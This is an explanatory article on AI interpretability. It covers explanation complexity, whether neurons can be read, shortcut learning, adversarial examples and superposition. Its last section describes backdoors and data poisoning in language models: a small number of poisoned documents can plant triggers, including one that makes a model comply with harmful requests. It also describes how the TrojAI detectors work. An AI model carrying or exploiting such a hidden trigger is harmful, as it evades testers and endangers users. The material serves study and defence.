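Turner and colleagues call connections between features interference weights if they are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. Anthropic had earlier found that many of these connections, or virtual weights, in Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of its smaller language models, joined features that were never active together across millions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The researchers suspected interference but had no trained transformer in which they could identify specific examples. They therefore trained one with a single layer and scored each virtual weight by how much it affected the output and whether it helped. If researchers could reliably identify interference weights, they could hope to delete them and have far fewer connections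 to explain. Until then, a reviewer who knew what every feature meant would still be unsure which connections the network uses.

### The cost of computing an explanation

Some explanations are easy to define but take a lot of computation to find. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) measures this difficulty by how the time needed to answer a question about a model grows with the model's size. For a given question, the paper defines one type of model as more interpretable than another if the question is computationally easier to answer for the first type.

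Their models take yes-or-no inputs and give a yes-or-no decision. Suppose that the lender asks 100 yes-or-no questions and refuses an applicant, who wants to know why. Barceló and colleagues would turn this into four more exact questions:

- **Fewest changes:** how few answers would have to be different for the lender to approve the loan?
- **Smallest sufficient reason:** what is the smallest set of the applicant's answers that guarantees a refusal, whatever the other answers are?
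- **Checking a reason:** does a particular set of answers guarantee a refusal?
- **Counting:** with some answers fixed, how many ways of filling in the rest lead to approval?

| Question | Linear model | Decision tree | Multilayer network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest changes | quick | quick | NP-complete |
| Smallest sufficient reason | quick | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Checking a reason | quick | quick | coNP-complete |
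| Counting | #P-complete | quick | #P-complete |

"Quickly" here means in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. For an NP-complete problem, a proposed solution can be checked quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. For a coNP-complete problem, a single counterexample can refute a claim, but confirming the claim may take a very long search. Computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems would remain hard even for a machine that could solve any NP problem instantly. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions, which is usually harder than finding one.

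With a points score, the applicant can find the fewest changes needed by ranking the answers by how many points changing each would save, then changing them in that order until the lender approves. This works because each change saves the same number of points regardless of the others. In a network, the effect of one change depends on the rest, so no such ranking exists and the applicant may have to test combinations of changes. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose which ten of 100 answers to change.

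Networks are never easier to explain than the other two types of model in this table, which supports the common view that they are less interpretable. Linear models and trees are harder to rank, because linear models are easier for finding the smallest sufficient reason and trees are easier for counting. Barceló and colleagues add that a quick method can approximate the count for linear models to any desired accuracy, whereas no such method exists for networks under standard assumptions. The time that the quick methods for trees take depends on the size of the tree, and a tree that reproduces a network's decisions could be enormous.

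Most of these results don't distinguish large networks from small ones, because the problems are already hard for networks with only a few layers. To compare depths, Barceló and colleagues used a finer classification of hard problems. They proved that the fewest-changes question is easier for networks with 6 layers than for networks with 36, provided the weights are not too precise and the classification's levels are distinct, which nobody has proved. This is a theoretical reason to expect deeper networks to be harder to explain. *Local vs. Global Interpretability* (2024) extended the framework from explanations of single decisions to explanations of a model's overall logic.

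Interpretability researchers more often look for a circuit, a small part of a network that is responsible for a particular behaviour. The lender's network has 200 neurons between its inputs and its output, so it has about 1.6 × 10^60 subsets of neurons. Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham analysed the computational complexity of this search in 2025. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) pursues automated searches with provable guarantees.

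Researchers make the search manageable with simplifying assumptions. A common one, according to *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024), is that each of the smallest parts performs exactly one operation. This makes it feasible to search large language models, but researchers can then generally find only circuits for algorithms they specified in advance. Different ways of doing the analysis can also produce distinct circuits for the same behaviour. The paper compares this to the Rashomon effect, in which many models fit one dataset, although here the competing accounts describe a single model.

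Hardness results of this kind concern the worst case. The proof for networks relies partly on their ability to imitate any logical formula, including formulas that encode very difficult puzzles. Some networks are therefore very hard to explain, but training may rarely or never produce them. Barceló and colleagues acknowledge this, and suggest looking for the characteristics that make a model hard to interpret in practice. They also do not claim that computational complexity is the right definition of interpretability, which usually depends on people. For example, a computer might quickly find that the smallest sufficient reason for a refusal consists of 60 answers, but such a long list would do little to help the applicant understand the decision.

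The results imply that if P and NP are different, as most computer scientists believe, no fast method can give a safety inspector exact answers to these questions for every network.

### Early measurements

Measurements on vision models of different sizes have mostly not shown that size itself makes networks harder to interpret. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann et al., 2023) reports a large experiment with human participants on nine networks, using the two most common methods for interpreting a network's internal units. The experiment found no effect of model size or training dataset size on interpretability, and the newest models even appeared less interpretable than older designs. Although the experiment was designed to test whether scaling had helped, its results are about equally good evidence that scaling had not hurt.

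Attempts to explain individual neurons in language models had poor results in 2023, even when the models were small. Anthropic (2023) studied a one-layer model and concluded that the neuron is not "a natural unit for human understanding". Raters scored explanations of the model's neurons on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning that the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. In the same year, an OpenAI project that used language models to write explanations of neurons found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. A one-layer model is tiny compared with commercial systems, so these results are hard to attribute to size.

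They did persuade much of the field to stop studying neurons directly. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders and other methods that translate a network's activations into a new set of features.

### Are neurons readable after all?

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this had been a mistake. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce the evidence that the essay disputes, including the OpenAI project and a well-known circuit found with Chris Olah in 2019. In that circuit, a network's car feature appeared to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, which the two presented as an example of superposition. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network reads the combination, and knows of no other published circuit in which a feature appears to spread this way.

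The essay's strongest evidence is an experiment on InceptionV1, the vision network used in much of the early work. Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with more modern design features, without changing its size or training data, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easily interpretable. Superposition from a shortage of neurons cannot explain the difference, because the number of neurons stayed the same.

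Cammarata also trained versions of the network across a 300-fold range of sizes and found all of them broadly legible. A small version might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger version had separate neurons for many kinds of car. This agrees with Zimmermann and colleagues' finding that size matters little in vision models, but conflicts with their finding that newer designs looked less interpretable. Cammarata's comparison is better controlled because it changes only the design, whereas the nine networks Zimmermann and colleagues compared differed in many ways. However, Zimmermann and colleagues relied on the responses of many participants, while Cammarata's essay relies largely on its author's judgement of legibility.

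For language models the evidence is more preliminary. Neurons in current language models can have positive or negative activations, and Cammarata counts each sign, or pole, separately. In audits of Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters, roughly 90% of poles had one main function, often with minor related ones. About 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. The essay reports similar results in models with trillions of parameters.

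These percentages depend on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", grew during training to detect "diy", and eventually detected "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata calls this one job that has branched, although someone who saw only the end result might call the neuron polysemantic, and thinks that most apparent polysemanticity has this kind of history. The essay itself warns that the percentages also depend on how weak activations are treated, and that a single score should be only a broad guide.

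*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), tested neurons in a more controlled way in one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only a few of its many blocks of neurons, called experts. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2% of the active expert neurons to zero at each step, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They then traced what caused each neuron to activate and what its activation did. Most neurons had a single role or one overwhelmingly more important than the rest, although some were genuinely polysemantic.

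AI agents also wrote descriptions of the neurons, and the researchers tested how well these predicted the neurons' behaviour. Given a description, another model could distinguish passages where the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. This test is fairly easy, because random text seldom contains what a specialised neuron detects. In a harder test, the researchers replaced a neuron's strong activations with values simulated from its description. This reversed 73% of the recoverable damage caused by switching the neuron off. The descriptions therefore contain a lot of information about the neurons, but someone who relied on them would still get part of the behaviour wrong.

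In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in Anthropic's fellows programme, looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Meta, adds the word "John" both in a question about a piece of security software and in a question about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Its output is easy to understand, but the inputs have nothing in common, so someone who studied only what activates the neuron would find it baffling. An automated description of its activations did not mention the name.

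Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a share of the occasions on which a neuron acts, not of neurons, so it does not mean that 99% of neurons have only one meaning. It is still strong evidence against the idea that neurons routinely mix unrelated concepts in their outputs. They also found that a neuron's output would mean roughly the same thing if they moved the neuron to most other layers, which makes it easier to compare neurons across a model.

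These studies undermine the 2023 view that researchers can learn almost nothing from single neurons. They are less relevant to superposition in general because, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* argues, polysemantic neurons and superposition are separate things. Two features at right angles on two neurons do not overlap, but if both directions lie at 45 degrees to the neurons, each neuron responds to both features. Conversely, every neuron in a model could have one clear function while features in the model's residual stream still overlap.

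In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects, roughly, clean neurons with confusing connections between them. MLP neurons are the ordinary neurons of a transformer, and all of these studies examine them. Linsefors argues that superposition everywhere would create too much noise, and that the residual stream has a much greater need for compression. If this is right, Cammarata could be correct about the neurons, and Turner and colleagues about the connections.

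### From readable neurons to a readable network

Even if every neuron has a clear description, a person may have to read a great many of them. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion parameters. For each one, the study measured how many neurons the model had to keep on each token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%, the figure from Tigges and colleagues. These are the results for the four families of dense models, which use all their neurons on every token:

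| Family | Parameters, smallest to largest | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

In all four families, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons needed rose in every family, because the total grew faster than the share fell. At ten seconds per neuron, reading the descriptions of the neurons needed for a single token would take about 39 hours for the smallest Gemma 3 model and 33 days for the largest.

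This is the most direct evidence that larger language models are harder to explain, and it suggests that the number of parts is the cause. The comparison is not entirely even, because a larger model starts with a lower loss, which makes a 2.9% rise a smaller absolute amount and a stricter limit. A reviewer who wants only the main reason for an output might also need far fewer neurons than it takes to keep the predictions almost unchanged.

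The post also casts doubt on how far the results from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B apply elsewhere. Tigges and colleagues did not prune the one expert that is always on. Counting that expert's neurons, the model keeps about 18% of its active neurons under their rule, compared with 7.8% of those in the chosen experts. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from how the models sort tokens between experts. The post's author has not yet run that check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

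Shone and Dunlap's findings about facts also show why readable neurons might not be enough to explain a model's answer. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although those neurons generally represented related concepts. A reviewer could recognise what each neuron represents and still have to work out how the neurons combine to produce the answer.

It is also unclear whether the descriptions hold for unusual inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, a reply to the two Goodfire publications, testingthewaters (2026) asks what texts the researchers used and proposes trying random gibberish, puzzles whose rules the model has to learn on the spot, and prompts written to defeat a model's safeguards. Tigges and colleagues report that they can describe a neuron most precisely when it fires strongly, which is also when the model depends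 on it most, but their figures do not show whether this is true for inputs unlike the text they studied. In the lender's network, neurons that behave exactly as described for every ordinary applicant might also be involved when an applicant falls in the narrow range of values where an extra missed payment improves their chances.

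## How does opacity hide flaws that nobody put there?

Training could accidentally produce a flaw in the lender's network that makes an extra missed payment sometimes improve an applicant's chances, and the lender might never notice. Developers usually check a model on a test set, which consists of examples kept out of training. This gives a good estimate of how often the model will be wrong on similar inputs, but it can easily miss a rare flaw. If the flaw affects one applicant in 10,000 and the lender tests 5,000, there is about a 61% chance that the test includes no affected applicant. If it includes one, the measured accuracy changes by only 0.02 percentage points.

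A programmer can find a rare fault in ordinary code by reading it. A line that approves anyone with exactly seven missed payments looks wrong even if it seldom applies. Software tools can also list the lines that no test has run, so reviewers know where to look next, though they still miss plenty of bugs.

Testers get no such help with the lender's network, because every applicant's numbers pass through the same 10,600 weights and a single test runs the whole program. Applicants differ in which of the first layer's roughly 79 million possible regions they fall into. Testing 5,000 applicants reaches at most 5,000 of those regions, and the parameter file does not show which of the others matter.

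A test score is even less informative about deliberate attacks. As the machine-learning researcher Ian Goodfellow (2018) points out, relying on the score means assuming that future inputs will resemble the test data and arrive independently of one another. An attacker can choose unusual inputs and repeat any that cause a mistake. A flaw that affects one ordinary applicant in 10,000 could then affect every application the attacker makes.

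### The pneumonia models

Some flaws escape testing because the test data contain them too. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known example, a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset, a network had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died as riskier than a random survivor. On another dataset, the gap was about 0.02.

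The project also tried a less accurate method that produced readable rules. According to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Doctors consider asthma a serious risk factor, but those the researchers asked thought the rule probably reflected a true pattern in the data, as Caruana recalls in AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*. Hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. A hospital that followed the rule might send asthmatic patients home, without the care that had kept them alive.

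More testing on the same kind of data would not have exposed the problem. Patients in the test set had received the same care as those in the training set, so the asthma rule made the predictions more accurate.

The researchers concluded that the network must have learned the rule as well. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without asthmatic patients or removing asthma from the inputs, but they were more worried about similar patterns they had not discovered. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. They decided not to use the network on patients and chose logistic regression. That model had also learned that asthma was protective, but the researchers could see the weight and change it.

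Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the datasets, which covers 14,199 patients, with a generalized additive model that included ten interactions between pairs of inputs. It had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.849 for boosted trees. The asthma pattern appeared again, and chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, which the original project had not recognised. The researchers suspected that these patients had also received earlier or more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it. An oddly shaped curve for heart rate led them to discover that the data contained no rates between 40 and 120, apparently because someone had entered every normal rate as zero.

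The case shows that a model can score well on a test and still contain a rule that would be dangerous in use, and that people can find such a rule by reading a model. It does not prove that the network contained the rule. Caruana and colleagues wrote that the network had "certainly" learned it, but they were inferring this, and Caruana (2017) said "probably" in a talk. The inference is reasonable because the pattern was real and helped prediction. Anyone who already suspected asthma could have checked by changing that one input and seeing how the network's output changed, but the readable rules gave people a reason to suspect it.

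The flaw came from the data, not from opacity, and it affected the readable models too. Whether it was a flaw depended on how people used the predictions. Caruana (2022) notes that the unrepaired model is correct for a health insurer, who wants to know what will happen to patients under the usual care. The model needs repair only before doctors use it to decide on treatment.

### Right answers for the wrong reasons

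Asthma had a medical connection to the outcome, but models can also rely on details that have nothing to do with the task. Researchers call this shortcut learning, or the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that appeared to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading subtle facial expressions and could not answer without seeing the questioner's face.

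*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar case in an image classifier that recognised horses with excellent test accuracy. The researchers used a feature attribution method to see which pixels influenced its answers. For some horse pictures, the most influential area was the lower left corner, where a small tag gave the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. When the researchers removed the tag, the classifier became much less confident that it was seeing a horse. When they added one to a picture of a Ferrari, its answer changed from "car" to "horse". The tag worked rather like a backdoor trigger, although nobody had planted it.

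This classifier used Fisher vectors, an older method that summarises small patches of an image statistically, rather than a neural network. A deep network trained on the same pictures relied on the horse and rider, and removing the tag barely changed its answer. However, it recognised aeroplanes partly by a shortcut, the filled-in edges of their pictures. The network accepted only square images, so the researchers had filled in the edges of other pictures, and for aeroplanes the filling was mostly plain blue. The researchers had inspected the network's attribution maps for all 20 kinds of object by hand without noticing this. They found it only after a program sorted the maps into groups, which suggests that a person checking examples one at a time can easily miss a shortcut even with an explanation of each answer.

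Shortcuts are a particular concern in medicine. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists studies in which diagnostic models exploited surgical markings on skin, the make of an MRI scanner or chest drains in X-rays. A chest drain is a treatment for a collapsed lung, so a model that relies on one may detect the condition in patients whom doctors have already diagnosed and miss it in those who most need a diagnosis. Some cues are not obvious to people, so a radiologist could look at the same images and have no reason to suspect a problem.

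More recent evidence comes from pathology, where large general-purpose models analyse images of tissue. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) reports on PathoROB, a test of 20 such models using 99,392 image patches from 34 medical centres. Several of the models grouped images more by the centre that produced them than by the biology they showed. A model may represent information that it never uses in a diagnosis, so the test also varied how closely the centre was tied to the correct answer. Errors increased with access to these technical cues, which is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the grouping alone.

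### Images that fool a network

Developers can fix a shortcut once they know about it, for example by cropping the tags out of the horse pictures. Adversarial examples have been harder to get rid of. Goodfellow traces the interest in them to Christian Szegedy, who showed in 2013 that changes too small for a person to see could make a network consistently misclassify an image. This was surprising because the networks recognised objects well in new photographs, and such a small change cannot turn one object into another.

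Early explanations of adversarial examples blamed overfitting or the networks' nonlinearity. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that networks are vulnerable mainly because they are too linear. A small colour photograph contains about 150,000 numbers. If a model takes a weighted sum of that many numbers, tiny changes to all of them can add up to a large change in the total. On this account, an ordinary linear model with enough inputs would be vulnerable too, even though its formula is simple.

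### Useful patterns that people cannot see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that networks learn patterns that really do predict the right answer but that people cannot interpret and small changes can destroy. They called these patterns non-robust features. For a task with two classes, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, let f(x) be a number that measures a pattern in the input x. The pattern is useful if, on average over the data,

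y · f(x) ≥ ρ

for some positive ρ. It is robustly useful if the average stays above some positive value even when an adversary makes the worst permitted small change to each input. Suppose one pattern has an average of 0.9, which small changes can lower to 0.8, and another has an average of 0.6, which they can lower to −0.4. Both help on ordinary images, but the second is brittle. Under attack, it points to the wrong class.

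Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea by slightly altering images so that a network would assign them to a different class, then labelling them with that class. To a person, the pictures look wrongly labelled, such as a cat labelled "dog". Yet a new network trained only on these pictures did well on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and got the same result. The alterations must have contained real information about dogs, or the new network could not have learned to recognise them.

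*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes, however, that many of these patterns are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. A network could give such a detail far more weight than a person would.

Crawford and colleagues also found that brittle patterns do not explain every adversarial example. They trained four more copies of a network from different random starting points and checked whether images that fooled the original also affected the copies. Networks trained on the same data tend to learn the same useful patterns, so an image that exploits one of those patterns should affect them all. If an image hardly affects the copies, it probably exploits a blind spot specific to the original. When each pixel could change by at most 3 brightness levels out of 255, about 40% of the images that fooled the original hardly affected the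 copies. At 8 levels, the figure was 0.2%, so blind spots matter mainly for the smallest changes.

The two weaknesses also respond differently to training. A method that makes a network less sensitive to small changes in its weights removed many blind spots but left the brittle patterns as easy to exploit as before. Adversarial training, which trains a network on adversarial examples with the correct labels, reduced both weaknesses. An attacker then needed changes about four times as large to exploit the brittle patterns.

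### Interference between features

Ilyas and colleagues' explanation concerns the data, while another concerns how a network stores what it has learned. Features in superposition interfere with one another, but this does little harm on ordinary inputs because few of them are active. Suppose, however, a feature overlaps with 200 others by 0.05 each, and a small change to an image activates all 200 at a strength of 0.1. The feature's reading then rises by 200 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 1, as if the feature were fully present.

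Elhage and colleagues noticed in 2022 that their toy models became more vulnerable to adversarial examples as superposition increased, but they hesitated to say how far this explained adversarial examples in practice. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) argued that superposition is a major cause and possibly the primary one. They confirmed the link in toy models with 100 features and 20 neurons, and showed that it runs both ways, since adversarial training reduced superposition.

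Their evidence from real networks is less direct, because nobody can yet adjust superposition in a real network or measure it exactly. Gorton and Lewis instead measured how accurately a sparse autoencoder could reconstruct the activations of ResNet18, a common image classifier. Reconstruction was more accurate for the adversarially trained versions, which suggests they have less superposition. They also found that the stronger of two attacks activated 2.8 times as many features as ordinary images in one late layer. Both results fit the theory, but neither shows that reducing superposition in a real network would make it more robust.

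Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, came closer to a direct test. They built small networks that had to pick the class with the most evidence. When a network had as many neurons as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples. When it had fewer, the classes overlapped, and the attacks closely followed the pattern expected from the overlaps. The theory also explained why an input that fools one network often fools another. This happened 98% of the time when the data forced the networks to arrange their features in the same way, but only 5% when the arrangements could differ freely.

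In image classifiers, the effects of an attack were easier to predict when the network had fewer neurons to represent its classes. When the layer just before the output had two neurons for ten classes, the correlation between the predicted and actual effects of an attack on the other classes was 0.89. With ten neurons, it fell to 0.16, although attacks still succeeded. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but may not be necessary.

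Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found a more serious problem for the simple version of the theory. They used sparse autoencoders to estimate how many features a layer effectively contains,

F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ)

where pᵢ is feature i's share of the total activation. If 200 features are equally active, F is 200, and a layer of 100 neurons has two effective features per neuron. If superposition causes the vulnerability, adversarial training should always lower this figure. On tasks with ten classes it often did, by as much as 60%. With only two classes, the number of features rose, sometimes to double. Wide networks also tended to gain features where narrow ones lost them. A network can therefore become more robust while its superposition increases, at least by this measure, which depends on the quality of the autoencoder.

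The two main explanations may be compatible. Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, suggests that adversarial training makes a network abandon brittle features, which leaves fewer features to store and so reduces superposition. In a toy model with 30 robust features and 70 brittle ones, adversarial training removed all the brittle features and none of the robust ones. But Elimadi had made the brittle features 30 times weaker than the others, so the model lost little by dropping them. The experiment shows that this sequence can occur, but Bereska and colleagues' results suggest that real networks do not always follow it.

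### Would a more readable network be harder to fool?

These explanations lead to different expectations about interpretability:

| Cause of adversarial examples | Would a more readable network be more robust? | Would adversarial training make a network more readable? |
|---|---|---|
| Too much linearity | Not necessarily, since a simple linear model can be vulnerable | No clear prediction |
| Brittle patterns | Only if it also stopped using patterns that people cannot interpret | Yes, because the remaining patterns would make more sense to people |
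| Blind spots in one network | No clear prediction | No clear prediction |
| Superposition | Yes, if it were more readable because its features overlapped less | Yes, because its features would overlap less |

Gorton and Lewis point out that if superposition is the main cause, research on interpretability and research on robustness have much the same goal. Making a network more interpretable or more robust would then also reduce how much it can represent, because superposition lets it represent more than it otherwise could.

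Adversarial training often makes image classifiers more readable, as both of the main explanations predict. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) adds that this does not carry over to other kinds of data, where robust patterns may not match anything that people perceive. Adversarial training can even make a model's behaviour harder to explain in those cases. Reduced superposition is also unlikely to be the whole reason for the improvement in image classifiers, since Bereska and colleagues found that some networks became more robust while gaining features.

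There is less evidence on whether models designed to be readable are more robust. *Are Inherently Interpretable Models More Robust?* (2025) compared models that predict the emotion in a piece of music. Under attack, an inherently interpretable model lost much less accuracy than the black boxes and, without adversarial training, performed about as well as networks that had received it. The result is encouraging but covers only one interpretable design on one task.

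## How does opacity hide deliberate tampering?

Testers sometimes find an accidental flaw because an ordinary input sets it off. This is much less likely with a backdoor, because the person who plants it can choose a trigger that ordinary inputs almost never contain. Without the trigger, the model behaves normally, so its test scores don't reveal the backdoor.

Suppose each of the five numbers on the lender's application form can take 20 values, which makes 3.2 million combinations. If a dishonest contractor trained the network to approve one particular combination, a test of 5,000 combinations picked at random would miss it 99.8% of the time. Language models accept far more inputs. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^15 three-token sequences, and testing them all at a million per second would take about 32 years.

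### Code and weights

If ordinary code made the lender's decisions, a reviewer might spot the contractor's exception by reading the program. In the network, the exception would consist of somewhat different values for the same 10,801 parameters. Nobody knows what those values should have been, so none of them would look out of place.

Malware scanners can also miss tampering, because they are designed to find malicious code that comes with a downloaded model, and a poisoned model may have none. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that "the model has effectively learned a conditional instruction", which is stored in the weights. However, The Hacker News (2026) reports that Microsoft's researchers found three practical signals that can indicate a poisoned language model. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) warns that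 very small edits to the weights could plant a backdoor in a capable AI agent, but says that frontier AI agents can detect such edits.

### Building on other people's work

The lender could avoid a dishonest contractor by training its own small network on its own records. Few developers of large models have that option. Typically, one organisation collects text that strangers have posted on the web, another trains a model on it, a third adapts the model, and a fourth builds it into a product. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, describes it as impractical for any single organisation to vet all the outside data and models it uses.

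Tampering could happen at many points in this chain. Reese and colleagues describe how researchers at the security company Wiz found weaknesses in AI platforms run by SAP and Hugging Face that gave them access to other customers' private models or related files. An insider would not need to break in. Reese and colleagues also cite press reports that an intern at ByteDance allegedly sabotaged the training of a model.

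A congressional investigation into American firms' use of Chinese open-weight models, published in November 2026 by the chairmen of two US House committees, gives some idea of how widely companies rely on models made by others. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that these models are already in use across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists the report's main examples as Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory.

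In a letter to DoorDash quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026), the chairmen had acknowledged the attraction of these models, mentioning competitive capabilities, lower costs and greater customisation. One product can also pass a model on to many more users. According to Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens*, Cursor built its Composer 2 product with Kimi, a Chinese model from Moonshot AI. Airbnb said that it relied overwhelmingly on American models and ran a limited number of Chinese ones through approved US providers. Using those providers gives Airbnb more control over where its data go but does not change the models' weights.

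On security, the committee found that the models' behaviour can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. This finding concerns the limits of testing, and it would apply equally to an American model whose internal workings nobody can interpret. The models' wide use is not evidence of tampering either.

Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". They ran TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attacks on widely deployed systems. Other researchers have found ordinary malicious code in models from repositories. The lack of known backdoors is reassuring only to the extent that the detectors work, and they work much better on some kinds of model than on others.

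### How much poisoned data does a backdoor need?

An outsider who cannot edit a model's weights directly might still influence its training data. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would need to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. At the 0.1% rate used in one earlier experiment, poisoning a model trained on 260 billion tokens would take roughly 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

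A team from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number could be far lower. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. In the main comparison, they used about 20 tokens of training text per parameter, so the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the training data.

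The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training tokens. A person reading the whole dataset to find them, at one document of that length per minute, would need nearly 300 years.

The backdoor was close to harmless because it only made the model produce gibberish when the trigger appeared. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it during the first stage of training, before a model learns to follow instructions. In a separate experiment with a 6.9-billion-parameter model, the trigger made the model switch from English to German. Again, the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data. Further training on clean text gradually weakened that backdoor.

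Souly and colleagues tested a more worrying behaviour only in fine-tuning, the later training that adapts an existing model. The trigger made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct comply with harmful requests. Without the trigger, the model still refused them, and its benchmark scores hardly changed. The attack needed about as many poisoned examples with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000.

These results do not show that 250 web pages could compromise a commercial chatbot. The largest model Souly and colleagues trained from scratch was far smaller than today's leading models, and they did not test whether the backdoors would survive the extensive training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Nor did they test complex behaviour, such as an agent taking harmful actions in a particular situation, which might require more poisoned data. The study does show that developers cannot rely on an enormous dataset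 to dilute a few poisoned documents until they have no effect.

### How TrojAI tested its detectors

A buyer often cannot check the training data because they may receive only the finished model. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies, announced TrojAI, a programme designed for this situation, in 2019 and started it in 2020. It aimed to build tools that could examine a trained model and detect whether someone had planted a trojan in it. In 2022, IARPA extended the work to more types of AI and to removing trojans.

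NIST and other test teams built 19,264 models for the programme and put trojans in about half of them. The models ranged from tiny networks, such as malware detectors, to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. The research teams could study a set of labelled models, but not the ones used in the official tests. Each team submitted a finished trojan detector, which NIST ran on machines isolated from the internet, so the researchers could not inspect the test models by hand or adjust a detector to suit them.

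The teams also experimented with linear probes, but most of their detectors used either weight analysis or trigger inversion.

Weight analysis treats a model's parameters as data. A program calculates summary figures for each layer, such as the average weight, the spread and the largest value. A classifier then learns, from models already known to be clean or trojaned, which patterns suggest tampering. This is usually fast because it doesn't require running the suspect model. In six of seven rounds, one team's detector took between 9 and 50 minutes to check all the test models. However, the method produces only a score, so the owner doesn't learn what the trigger is or what it does.

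Trigger inversion uses the model's behaviour to search for a small change that, when added to many different inputs, pushes the model towards one particular answer. Any change it finds is a candidate trigger for the reviewer to test. The search takes a lot of computation and relies on the trigger being small and having a consistent effect. It can fail when several triggers lead to the same answer or when the trigger looks like ordinary data.

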